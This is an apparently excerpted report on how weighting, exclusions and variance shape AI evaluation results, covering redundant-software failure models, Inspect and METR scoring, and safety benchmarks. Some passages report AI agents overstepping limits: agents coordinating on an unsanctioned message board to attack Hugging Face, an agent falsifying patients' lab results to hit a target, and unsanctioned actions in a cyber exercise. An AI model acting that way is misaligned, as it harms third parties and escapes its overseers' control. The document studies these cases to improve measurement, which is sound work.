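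Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional bad one. If one run in ten goes wrong, there is a 73% chance that none of the three will be bad. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) uses three seeds by default and reports the mean. A mean of 10% could come from three runs that each misbehave 10% of the time, or from runs with rates of 0%, 0% and 30%. Listing the three rates would show which. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a second seed for only three of its medical fine-tunes, and with two runs the chance of seeing no bad one rises to 81%.

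Training a language model also involves more than one seed, with one for pretraining on a large body of text and another for later fine-tuning. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Zhong and colleagues, which found that in BERT, an older type of language model, a new pretraining seed added less disagreement between the models' predictions than a new fine-tuning seed did. Safety behaviour may not follow the same pattern. According to the 2026 paper, earlier comparisons of how models refuse requests had never used separate pretraining runs of the same data recipe.

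The paper also warns that comparisons of two models have not corrected for random variation in each model's sampled replies. It cites a 2026 study by Larsen in which changing the sampling seed and temperature (a setting that controls randomness) flipped a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts. A researcher who asks two models each prompt once would therefore find disagreements even if the models were identical.

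When episodes are independent, the correction is to subtract the sampling variance from the observed variance between runs. Suppose several runs have failure rates of about 10%, each measured on 100 episodes, and the observed rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 points. Variances add, so the runs' true failure rates have an estimated standard deviation of √(25 − 9) = 4 points.

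### When instances fail on the same tasks

Two instances may tend to fail on the same tasks, which their individual failure rates don't show. This matters if a developer uses one model to check another or takes a majority vote among several. Software engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that separately written versions of a program would rarely fail together.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a population of all the versions that programmers might write. Let θ(x) be the share of that population that fails on task x. If we choose two versions independently, they both fail on task x with probability θ(x)². For a randomly chosen task, the probability that both fail is the average of this square:

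E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates, which is what we would get if the failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ over tasks, which can't be negative.

Suppose versions never fail on half of the tasks and fail 20% of the time on the other half. The chance that two versions fail together is 0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 2%, which is twice the 1% found by squaring the average failure rate of 10%. If the first version fails, the task must come from the harder half, so the second has a 20% chance of failing rather than 10%.

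Versions fail independently only if every task is equally hard, apart from tasks that never come up. A low failure rate doesn't guarantee independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions cuts this rate by a factor of about 100, but would cut it by a factor of more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

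Their result is an average over all pairs of versions, and a particular pair may do better or worse. For example, two versions that fail on entirely different tasks never fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On average, majority votes among three versions were still about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some trios did worse than some single versions.

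The formula also covers copies of one AI model, provided that each copy responds independently. θ(x) is then the model's own failure probability on task x. If the model always gives the same response to a task, θ(x) is either 0 or 1, and a second copy fails whenever the first does. Littlewood and colleagues note that identical copies of ordinary programs likewise repeat the same design faults. On hard tasks, adding copies to a vote can raise the failure rate. If a model fails a task 60% of the time, a majority of three copies fails it 65% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the number of copies grows.

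Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to versions built by different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A(x) and method B has difficulty θ_B(x), the average chance that both fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance between the two methods' failure rates can be negative. Suppose A's versions fail 20% of the time on the first half of the tasks and never on the second half, while B's do the reverse. Each method then has an average failure rate of 10%, but the two never fail on the same task. Models from two developers may therefore check each other better than models from two training runs of one recipe, if the developers' models tend to fail on different tasks.

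Littlewood and Miller also show that tasks and versions can swap roles in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If we choose one instance at random and give it two random tasks, the chance that it fails both is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in failure rate between *instances*. For the ten instances above, that is 1% + 0% = 1% if they all fail equally often, and 1% + 9% = 10% if one always fails and the others never do.

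### Agents that communicate

These formulas assume that one instance's failure doesn't cause another's, which may not be true of agents that can communicate. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, many of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to investigate.

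METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The failure rate depends on the unit and on which units the evaluator includes:

| Unit | Failures | Rate |
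|---|---|---|
| Agent launched | About 700 of tens of thousands | A few per cent at most |
| Agent that used the message board | About 700 of 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agent on the board for at least four hours before the attack | Over 90% of 533 | Over 90% |
| Evaluation | 1 of 1 | 100%, from one observation |
| Incident | 1 | None without a count of comparable evaluations or a period of time |

The first row is an estimate of how common participation was among all the agents OpenAI launched. The second and third rows cover agents that had already found the board. The 1,200 include agents that used it at any time from July 8 to July 13, while the 533 were already established there when the attack began.

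If each model counts as one instance with equal weight, the share of agents on the board that joined the attack is about 45% instead of 58%. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of an internal research model and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for use of the board, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from Sol. Very roughly, this means that 60% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 30% of Sol's. The 30% is especially uncertain because it depends on METR's rounded estimate of 5%. It also comes from a test in which OpenAI had turned off the filters against cyber misuse.

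The 700 agents did not decide independently. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a success. Some agents assigned work to others, and 9 of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. METR also found that agents joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers and thought the attack would help the group.

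Suppose, for example, that an evaluation launches 1,000 agents and each has a 10% chance of misbehaving. If they act independently, the number that misbehave will nearly always be between 80 and 120. Now suppose that in one evaluation out of ten, a message board forms and every agent joins in the misbehavior, while in the other nine none misbehave. The average is still 10%, but a single evaluation will produce either 0 or 1,000 failures. Its thousand results amount to one observation of whether a board formed. Adding another thousand agents to the same evaluation would provide little information about how often boards form. Ten separate evaluations of 100 agents each would provide more, if boards form as readily in smaller groups.

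The Hugging Face incident falls between these extremes, since about 500 of the agents that used the board did not take part. Their behaviour is some evidence of how agents act once such a board exists, but it can't show how often a new evaluation would lead to an attack. METR did not investigate whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, but it does mention that OpenAI's agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, so boards had formed more than once. To estimate how often a board leads to an attack, OpenAI would also have to count the boards that did not lead to one.

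## Which weightings do published evaluations use, and how much do they change the results?

Evaluation software has default rules for combining results, so evaluators use a weighting even if they never choose one. In published evaluations, switching to another reasonable weighting sometimes changes a score by less than a percentage point and sometimes cuts it almost in half.

### Defaults in evaluation software

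Inspect is UK AISI's open-source program for testing AI models. It calls a task a "sample" and one pass through all the tasks an "epoch", so five epochs give five attempts at each task. AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains that Inspect first combines the attempts at each task and then combines the tasks. By default, Inspect takes the mean at both steps, so the result for one model is its task-weighted rate. In the invented table, this gives instance A a failure rate of 30%, whereas pooling its 100 episodes gives 14%.

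UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists several alternatives to the mean for the first step, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent succeeds in exactly three of its five attempts at every task:

| Rule for combining the five attempts | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Mean (the default) | 60% |
| Most common result | 100% |
| Best result | 100% |
| 1 if at least four attempts succeed, otherwise 0 | 0% |
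| Estimated probability that all five attempts succeed | 0% |

One Inspect log can also contain two weightings. The accuracy metric uses one combined score per task, but the frequency metric, which reports how often each result occurs, counts every scored attempt separately. The failure rates can differ when some attempts have no score. If an agent fails one of five scored attempts at the first task and the only scored attempt at the second, accuracy implies a failure rate of (20% + 100%) / 2 = 60%, while frequency gives 2 / 6, or 33%.

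Inspect can report a score for each category of tasks and an overall score. By default, it calculates the overall score from all the tasks, so a category with 200 tasks counts four times as much as one with 50. With the setting `all="groups"`, the overall score is the mean of the category scores.

Another open-source program, lm-evaluation-harness, also weights each part of a benchmark by its number of questions by default, according to its documentation, *Groups & Benchmarks*. Users can weight the parts equally by setting `weight_by_size` to false. The program combines the 57 subjects of MMLU using the default. If a model answers 90% of 200 questions correctly in one subject and 50% of 50 questions in another, the default score is 82%, and equal weight per subject gives 70%. The documentation's term for the default is "micro average". If we count each question as a task and each subject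 as a task family, the default is the task-weighted average, and the alternative weights families equally.

The two programs treat repeated attempts differently. lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* lists `take_first` as the default, so only the first attempt at each question counts. An evaluator who requests 64 attempts per question without changing this setting gives 63 of them zero weight. If the attempts are independent, this doesn't bias the score, but it discards most of the data.

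### METR's time horizon

METR's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that an AI system can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. METR estimates it from about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. Each AI system usually attempts each task eight times.

METR doesn't average these results directly. It fits a curve for each system,

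probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The fitting procedure looks for the values of h and β that make the observed success rates most likely, and it multiplies each task's contribution by 1 / √(family size).

A task from a family of 20 therefore has a weight of about 0.22, and the whole family has a weight of √20, or about 4.5, compared with 1 for a task with no relatives. The family would have 20 times the weight of the single task if all tasks were weighted equally, and the same weight if all families were.

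In the earlier example, the agent fails 60% of the time on twelve versions of a mailbox scenario and never fails on three unrelated scenarios. Its failure rate is 48% with equal weight per task and 15% with equal weight per family. The square-root rule gives the mailbox family √12 / (√12 + 3), or about 54%, of the weight, which makes the failure rate 32%.

METR's square-root rule resembles the mixed-effects weights described earlier, which depend on how similar results are within a group. It gives a family of two tasks the same weight as a within-family correlation of 0.41 would, and a family of 20 the same weight as a correlation of 0.18 would, so no single correlation reproduces METR's weights. They would suit a set of tasks in which larger families are more varied.

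In March 2026, METR recalculated its results under other assumptions:

| Change | Effect on 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Give every task equal weight | Less than 10% |
| Drop SWAA, a set of 66 very short tasks | Less than 10% |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Fit a different kind of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |

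The last row also describes a change of weights, because leaving out a task gives it a weight of zero. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks. Leaving out those 34 lowers the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the longest of any model, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. On four of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The suite also has few tasks long enough to test a model as capable as Opus 4.6.

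Removing 15% of the tasks changed Opus 4.6's result far more than reweighting all of them did. Weighting by family size doesn't account for how well a model did on each task, but the removed public tasks happened to include several on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well.

A fitted time horizon can also fall when a failure is changed to a success, which never lowers a weighted average success rate. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which moves the point where it crosses 50% towards longer tasks. The earlier limits on how far reweighting can move an average therefore don't apply to time horizons.

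### Three weightings of the same tasks

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested how much a comparison of statistical methods depends on the weights. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They hid the results for some task families, fitted curves to the rest, and checked how well the curves predicted the hidden results.

They repeated this check with three sets of weights. If an AI system makes n attempts at a task that belongs to a family of m tasks, the weight of each attempt is

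- 1 / n for equal weight per task
- 1 / (mn) for equal weight per family
- 1 / (√m n) for METR's square-root rule.

Dividing by n keeps tasks that the system attempted more often from counting more. Nguyen and Fithian say the first weighting is meant to represent a task drawn at random and the second a family drawn at random. The square root is a compromise that corresponds to neither draw.

They combined the three weightings with four measures of prediction error, giving 12 comparisons. Both of their new models, which allow difficulty to rise unevenly with task length, had lower average errors than the baseline model in all 12. The second model is fitted without family weights because it estimates how similar the tasks in a family are.

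The weighting does affect how the baseline compares with METR's original method in Nguyen and Fithian's results. The baseline uses the same steepness β for every AI system, whereas METR's method estimates a separate β for each. The baseline did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except the error in 50% time horizons with equal weight per task. An evaluator who cares only about that error would prefer METR's method if tasks count equally, and the baseline if task families do. Nguyen and Fithian don't report the size of the difference, so it may be too small to matter in practice.

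### Small and large effects in benchmarks

A benchmark's ranking may hardly depend on the weighting if all the systems attempt the same wide range of tasks. Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *GENEB*, tested 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories. Their score is a correlation, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The rankings with equal weight per task and equal weight per category had a correlation of 0.988. Changing the weighting moved scores by 0.009 on average, and the top five models stayed the same, except that two swapped places.

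Other weightings could still change the order. With equal weight per category, GenomeOcean-500M scores 0.550 and eccDNAMamba scores 0.419. But eccDNAMamba leads by 0.599 to 0.475 on tasks about which stretches of DNA are open to the cell's machinery. It would take the overall lead if these tasks received more than about 55% of the total weight and the other twelve categories shared the rest equally. That weighting would be sensible for a laboratory that studies mainly this question, though odd for a general ranking.

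The effect was also small in *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well seven AI research agents could find the papers cited in 72 expert surveys. The best agent found 20.92% of all the cited papers when the surveys were pooled. Weighting each survey equally raised the agents' scores by 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points and did not change their ranking. By the covariance formula, scores rise this way when agents find a smaller share of the papers for surveys that cite more of them.

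The variation in list length limits this effect. The average list has 53 papers, with a standard deviation of 20.6, or 39% of the mean. The two averages can therefore differ by at most 39% of the standard deviation of an agent's scores across surveys. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test three times, the pooled scores had standard deviations of up to 3 points, so chance could change the scores more than the weighting does.

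Even here, giving each survey equal weight could have reversed the order of DeepSeek and Qwen. DeepSeek found 4.61% of the papers and Qwen 4.35%, so they would have swapped places if the new weighting had raised Qwen's score by over 0.26 points more than DeepSeek's.

Weighting can change results much more when some groups are very small. *RealCompanion* (2026) tests how well AI systems understand people from long records of their conversations. In one comparison, seven people contribute 1, 4, 4, 20, 39, 123 and 213 test items. A word-matching method scores 0.248 when the items are pooled and 0.424 when each person has equal weight. The person with a single item gets one seventh of the weight, so a perfect score on that item adds 0.143 to the average.

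The score of 0.424 is higher than the method's score for any of the other six people. On a smaller set of 167 items, a standard keyword-search method scores 0.347 when all items are pooled and 0.658 when each person has equal weight. The equal-weight score is higher because the method scores perfectly for three people who have only one or two items each. *RealCompanion* therefore reports the pooled scores in its main text, with the equal-weight scores beside them.

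When one group is very large, it can dominate a pooled result. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI agents can fix problems in 12 open-source software projects. The web toolkit Django supplies about 46% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If each project had equal weight, Django's share would fall to 1/12, or about 8%.

Weighting projects equally, instead of tasks, could change how large an improvement appears. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a technique for reducing the computation that a coding agent needs. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent using it solves 32.4% of the tasks, compared with 27.0% for a simpler technique that needs similar computation. If the whole 5.4-point gain came from Django tasks, it would be nearly 12 points on Django but only about 1 point with equal weight per project. If it came evenly from the other 11 projects, the equally weighted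 gain would be about 9 points.

### Violations per run and per scenario

Safety tests often contain fewer scenarios than capability benchmarks contain questions, so each scenario affects the overall result more. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a target only by breaking a rule. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. An agent based on MiniMax-M2.7 reached the target by falsifying the laboratory results of 25 others.

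Each scenario has two prompts, one that demands the result and one that only offers an incentive for it. Li and colleagues ran 12 models once on each prompt, for up to 80 runs per model. A panel of AI judges rated the severity of each run from 0 to 5, and runs with a median rating of 3 or more counted as violations.

Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations, while Grok 4.20 had violations in 62.8% of its runs. All the models together had 298 violations in 950 runs, or 31.4%. Averaging the models' rates with equal weight gives 31.3%. The two averages are close because every model completed between 74 and 80 runs.

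The choice of scenarios could move the average much further. Li and colleagues compare two scenarios in which an agent analyses experimental data and reports whether the results meet a statistical threshold. Violations occurred in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. Suppose an evaluator added ten more versions of one of these scenarios, all with the same violation rate as the original. With equal weight per scenario, the overall rate would rise to about 38% if the evaluator added versions of the journal scenario and fall to 26% if they added versions of the grant scenario.

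Healthcare also supplies 19 of the 40 scenarios. Weighting the benchmark's six subject areas equally would reduce healthcare's share from 47.5% to 16.7%. If violations were 20 percentage points more common in healthcare than elsewhere, equal weighting would lower the overall violation rate by about 6 points.

Another choice is whether to count runs or scenarios. Because each scenario has two prompts, an evaluator can report the share of runs with a violation, the share of scenarios in which at least one prompt led to a violation, or the share in which both did. The published counts give all three:

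| Model | Runs | Scenarios, at least one prompt | Scenarios, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12 / 74 (16.2%) | 10 / 36 (27.8%) | 2 / 36 (5.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 / 80 (21.2%) | 11 / 40 (27.5%) | 6 / 40 (15.0%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23 / 80 (28.8%) | 16 / 40 (40.0%) | 7 / 40 (17.5%) |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 23 / 80 (28.8%) | 13 / 40 (32.5%) | 10 / 40 (25.0%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27 / 80 (33.8%) | 19 / 40 (47.5%) | 8 / 40 (20.0%) |
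| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28 / 78 (35.9%) | 17 / 38 (44.7%) | 11 / 38 (28.9%) |

The scenario columns leave out scenarios for which only one of the two runs was valid.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview have the same number of violations in the same number of runs. But gpt-oss-20b's violations are spread over 16 scenarios and Qwen's over 13, because Qwen more often breaks the rules under both prompts in the same scenario. Kimi has a lower violation rate than MiniMax per run but a higher one per scenario. The ranking therefore depends on whether violations are counted per run or per scenario, but the differences are only two or three scenarios, which is too few to show which model is safer.

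The relative weight of the two prompts can also change which model has the higher violation rate. GLM-5.1 has violations in 27.5% of its runs with the incentive prompt and 22.5% with the demand, while gpt-oss-20b has 22.5% and 35%. With equal weights, GLM-5.1 has the lower average, at 25% against 28.8%, but it would have the higher average if the incentive prompt had more than about 71% of the weight. An evaluator mostly interested in violations that nobody demanded might well choose such a weight.

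### Attack success per attempt and per behaviour

Tests of a model's safeguards involve a similar choice. The evaluator starts with a list of harmful behaviours, such as writing a phishing email, and makes several attempts to get the model to perform each one. The evaluator can then report the share of attempts that succeed or the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt succeeds.

Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 100 behaviours, and 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 10%. The share of behaviours with at least one success is also 10% if all the successes come from ten behaviours, but it is 100% if each behaviour has exactly one success.

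The difference can be larger if the evaluator stops testing each behaviour after the first success. Suppose an attacker elicits one behaviour on the first attempt and fails to elicit another in ten attempts. The success rate is 9% per attempt (1 of 11) and 50% per behaviour (1 of 2). If the second behaviour had been tested with 100 failed attempts instead of ten, the rate per attempt would have fallen to about 1%, although the safeguards would be no stronger. Pooling attempts under this stopping rule gives the most weight to the behaviours that are hardest to elicit.

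Both programs can report either figure. If a successful attack counts as a correct answer, averaging over the attempts at each behaviour and then over behaviours gives the average success rate per attempt, with equal weight per behaviour. In the example with early stopping, this average is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, instead of the pooled 9%. Replacing the first average with pass@k estimates the share of behaviours for which at least one of k attempts would succeed.

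AISI's halted cyber-attack exercise also produces different figures for different units. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, which gives a failure rate of 8.2% per run and an average of 1.9 actions in the runs that had any. The average measures how much an agent did once it had started, and would be the same if the ten runs had come from an exercise with 10,000 runs.

Weighting the models differently could also change the failure rate. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol account for 78 of the runs, or 64%, but would have only 29% of the weight if the seven models counted equally. The equal-weight rate depends on which models the ten runs belong to. If all ten were Mythos 5's, its failure rate would be 10 / 43, or 23%, and the average over the seven models would be 3.3%. If the ten runs were instead spread over the five least-tested models in proportion to each model's share of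 their 44 runs, each of those models would have a failure rate of 23%, and the average over all seven would be 16%.

### Episodes with a weight of zero

Leaving an episode out of the denominator gives it a weight of zero and raises the weights of the others. If the excluded episodes make up a share m of all episodes and the rest have a failure rate of r, the failure rate for the full set lies between (1 − m)r, if none of the excluded episodes failed, and (1 − m)r + m, if all of them did.

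Li and colleagues exclude runs in which an error in the test environment prevented a valid result. Llama 4 Maverick lost six of its 80 runs this way, more than any other model. Its reported violation rate is 12/74, or 16.2%. Over all 80 runs, the rate would be 15% if none of the six excluded runs had been violations and 22.5% if all of them had. GPT-5.5 completed all of its runs and has a rate of 21.2%, so Llama 4 Maverick's rate would be higher only if all six were violations. That would be surprising, since only about a sixth of its other runs were violations.

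That reasoning depends on the errors being unrelated to the agent's behaviour. If an agent tends to break its environment while tampering with files, violations could be more common in the missing runs than in the rest.

*FlyAOC* (2026) tests whether AI agents can extract facts about 100 fruit-fly genes from scientific papers. By contrast, it gives a score of zero to a run that crashes or returns nothing. Suppose an agent finds half the facts for each of 90 genes and crashes on the other ten. With equal weight per gene, it scores 45% if crashes count as zero and 50% if they are excluded. *FlyAOC*'s main score weights each fact equally, so a crash on a gene with 50 known facts lowers the score ten times as much as a crash on a gene with five.

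The two rules suit different kinds of error. A crashed run gives a researcher nothing, so zero is a fair score. In a safety test, though, counting every error as a violation would make an agent look dangerous because of a faulty server, and counting every error as safe would improve an agent's score when it crashes.

Inspect similarly distinguishes wrong answers from answers that weren't scored. In an example from UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a model answers one of four tasks correctly and another incorrectly. The scoring program crashes on the third, and on the fourth the AI grader returns a verdict that Inspect can't parse. If the evaluation continues after the crash, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, because only the first two tasks count. Scoring the other two as zero would lower the accuracy to 1/4.

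If the third task had instead crashed while the model was still working on it, the evaluator could have set Inspect to score the unfinished attempt. If the attempt were scored as incorrect, the accuracy would fall to 1/3.

Empty answers and refusals stay in the denominator and score zero by default. This makes sense in a test of ability, where a model that gives no answer has not solved the problem. In a test with harmful requests, however, a refusal is usually the desired response, so the evaluator needs a scoring rule that gives refusals full marks.

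Exclusions can also affect some groups more than others. *Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark, combines datasets that contain only attacks, only harmless messages, or both. It reports an F1 score for the pooled data and an average F1 score that weights datasets equally but leaves out those with only one kind of message, for which it treats F1 as undefined. A false alarm in a dataset of only harmless messages therefore lowers the pooled score but does not affect the average.

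Four of the models that Li and colleagues test also serve on their panel of judges, and each model's verdicts on its own runs get a weight of zero. Including these verdicts would change the results of 6 of 318 runs, all from a violation to no violation, and would not change the models' ranking.

An exclusion can be harder to see when a task has several attempts. If one of two attempts is correct and the other has no verdict, Inspect by default gives the task a score of 1. The missing attempt's weight goes to the correct one, so the task keeps its full weight in the overall score. The summary lists one scored task and no unscored tasks, and the missing verdict appears only in the records of the individual attempts.

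## How does the weighting change the uncertainty of the estimate?

If the evaluator in the invented example repeated the whole test with the same instances, tasks and numbers of episodes, some results would change by chance, and so would the averages. The *standard error* of an average is the typical size of these changes. With enough data, the range within about two standard errors of the estimate is a *95% confidence interval*, meaning that 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value. Five averages of the same 120 episodes can have five different standard errors, because some averages give a lot of weight to a few episodes.

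### Effective sample size

If an instance fails a task with probability r, its observed failure rate over n independent episodes has a variance of r(1 − r)/n. A weighted average over cells, in which cell c has weight W_c, therefore has a variance of

Σ W_c² r_c(1 − r_c) / n_c,

and its standard error is the square root of that sum. In the invented table, r(1 − r)/n is 0.001 for A on task 1, 0.025 for A on task 2 and 0.008 for B on task 2. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two cells on task 2, which have only 10 and 20 episodes.

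The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the cost of unequal weights as an *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight of a single episode. For the task-weighted rate, each of the 90 episodes on task 1 has a weight of 1/180, and each of the 30 on task 2 has a weight of 1/60. The weights sum to one and their squares sum to 90/180² + 30/60² = 1/90, so the 120 episodes are worth only 90.

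| Average | Result | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode-weighted | 25% | 120 | 3.1 points |
| Task-weighted | 40% | 90 | 4.3 points |
| Instances-first | 37.5% | 82 | 4.8 points |
| Instance-weighted | 47% | 67 | 4.8 points |
| Tasks-first | 55% | 51 | 6.0 points |

Kish's formula is only a rough guide here because it assumes that every episode has the same variance. The instance-weighted rate has a smaller effective sample size than the instances-first average but about the same standard error, because it gives very little weight to A's 10 episodes on task 2.

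Chance can't explain the 30-point gap between the first and last rows. If every cell had a hundred times as many episodes and the same failure rates, each standard error would be a tenth as large, and the five averages would stay the same.

### More tasks or more attempts

These standard errors apply only to instances A and B on tasks 1 and 2. A claim about other tasks is less certain. Suppose the evaluator draws M tasks at random from a large population and makes N independent attempts at each. The tasks' true failure rates p have some variance τ² across the population. The observed rate for a task also contains noise from the attempts, with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. This noise averages zero on every task, so the two variances add up. Averaging M independent tasks then divides the total by M:

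variance of the mean = (τ² + E[p(1 − p)] / N) / M,

where E stands for the average over the population of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu derive this formula for success rates, and it's the same for failure rates.

More attempts per task reduce only the second term. The first, τ²/M, falls only if the evaluator adds tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance of a single attempt at a task is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts reduce the variance of the mean by a third, six reduce it by five ninths, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of tasks, with one attempt at each, halves the variance and takes the same number of episodes as making two attempts at each of the original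 tasks.

In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, an agent makes 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and succeeds 48.25% of the time. The standard error is 7.3 percentage points if the 20 tasks represent a wider population. If the claim concerns only these 20 tasks, the evaluator should leave out the variance between tasks, which gives 2.0 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 independent tasks gives 2.5 points, which is too small for a claim about the wider population and too large for a claim about only these tasks.

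Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two quantities *generalized accuracy* and *benchmark accuracy* in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then correctly claim that one model is better on the benchmark without having shown that it is better on similar questions.

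The benefit of extra episodes also depends on the balance between the two kinds of variance. A group of models in the NIST study averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Their results varied more between questions on the tables, and more between attempts at the same question on the fallacies. For a claim about similar questions, repeating the same questions would therefore help more with the fallacies than with the tables.

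Unequal weights also affect the variance that comes from differences between tasks. If task k has weight w_k, this variance is τ²Σw_k², so the tasks are equivalent to 1/Σw_k² equally weighted ones. In the invented table, episode weighting gives the two tasks weights of 3/4 and 1/4, which makes them equivalent to 1.6 equally weighted tasks. Episode weighting gave the smallest standard error for these particular tasks, but equal task weights can be more precise for a claim about other tasks. In a log with 910 episodes on one task and 10 on each of nine others, the pooled rate is based on the equivalent of only 1.2 tasks instead of ten.

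Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, use the same division of the variance to plan tests of robots that open doors and drawers in randomly assembled shelves. If each robot gets its own random layouts, the number of layouts needed per robot is at least

2(1.96 + 0.84)² (σ² + B/J) / δ².

Here σ² is the variance in success rate between layouts, B is the noise from one attempt at each task in a layout, J is the number of attempts per task and δ is the true gap between the robots. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting the gap in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

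Suppose σ² is 0.04, B is 0.05 and the gap is 10 percentage points. With one attempt per task, each robot needs 142 layouts. Five attempts per task reduce this to 79, and unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 63. If both robots use the same layouts, and a difficult layout lowers both robots' success rates equally, 16 layouts are enough with five attempts per task. However, Gläßer and colleagues warn that developers may tune their robots to shared layouts they know in advance.

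### Clustered standard errors

The formulas so far assume that the evaluator draws each task independently, but many tests contain groups of related questions. For these, Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences. In its simplest form, the evaluator subtracts the overall mean s̄ from every score s, adds up the differences within each group, or cluster, and squares the totals. With n scores in all, the standard error is

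(1/n) √( Σ_c (Σᵢ (s_ic − s̄))² ),

where s_ic is the i-th score in cluster c. If the scores in a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative differences tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they tend to be high or low together, the differences add up and the standard error is larger.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

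| Benchmark | What the questions in a cluster share | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 points | 1.34 points |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 0.86 points | 1.62 points |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 points | 0.51 points |

DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for this clustering roughly triples the standard error. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H also has several questions per passage, but clustering hardly changes its standard error, so evaluators have to measure the effect on each benchmark.

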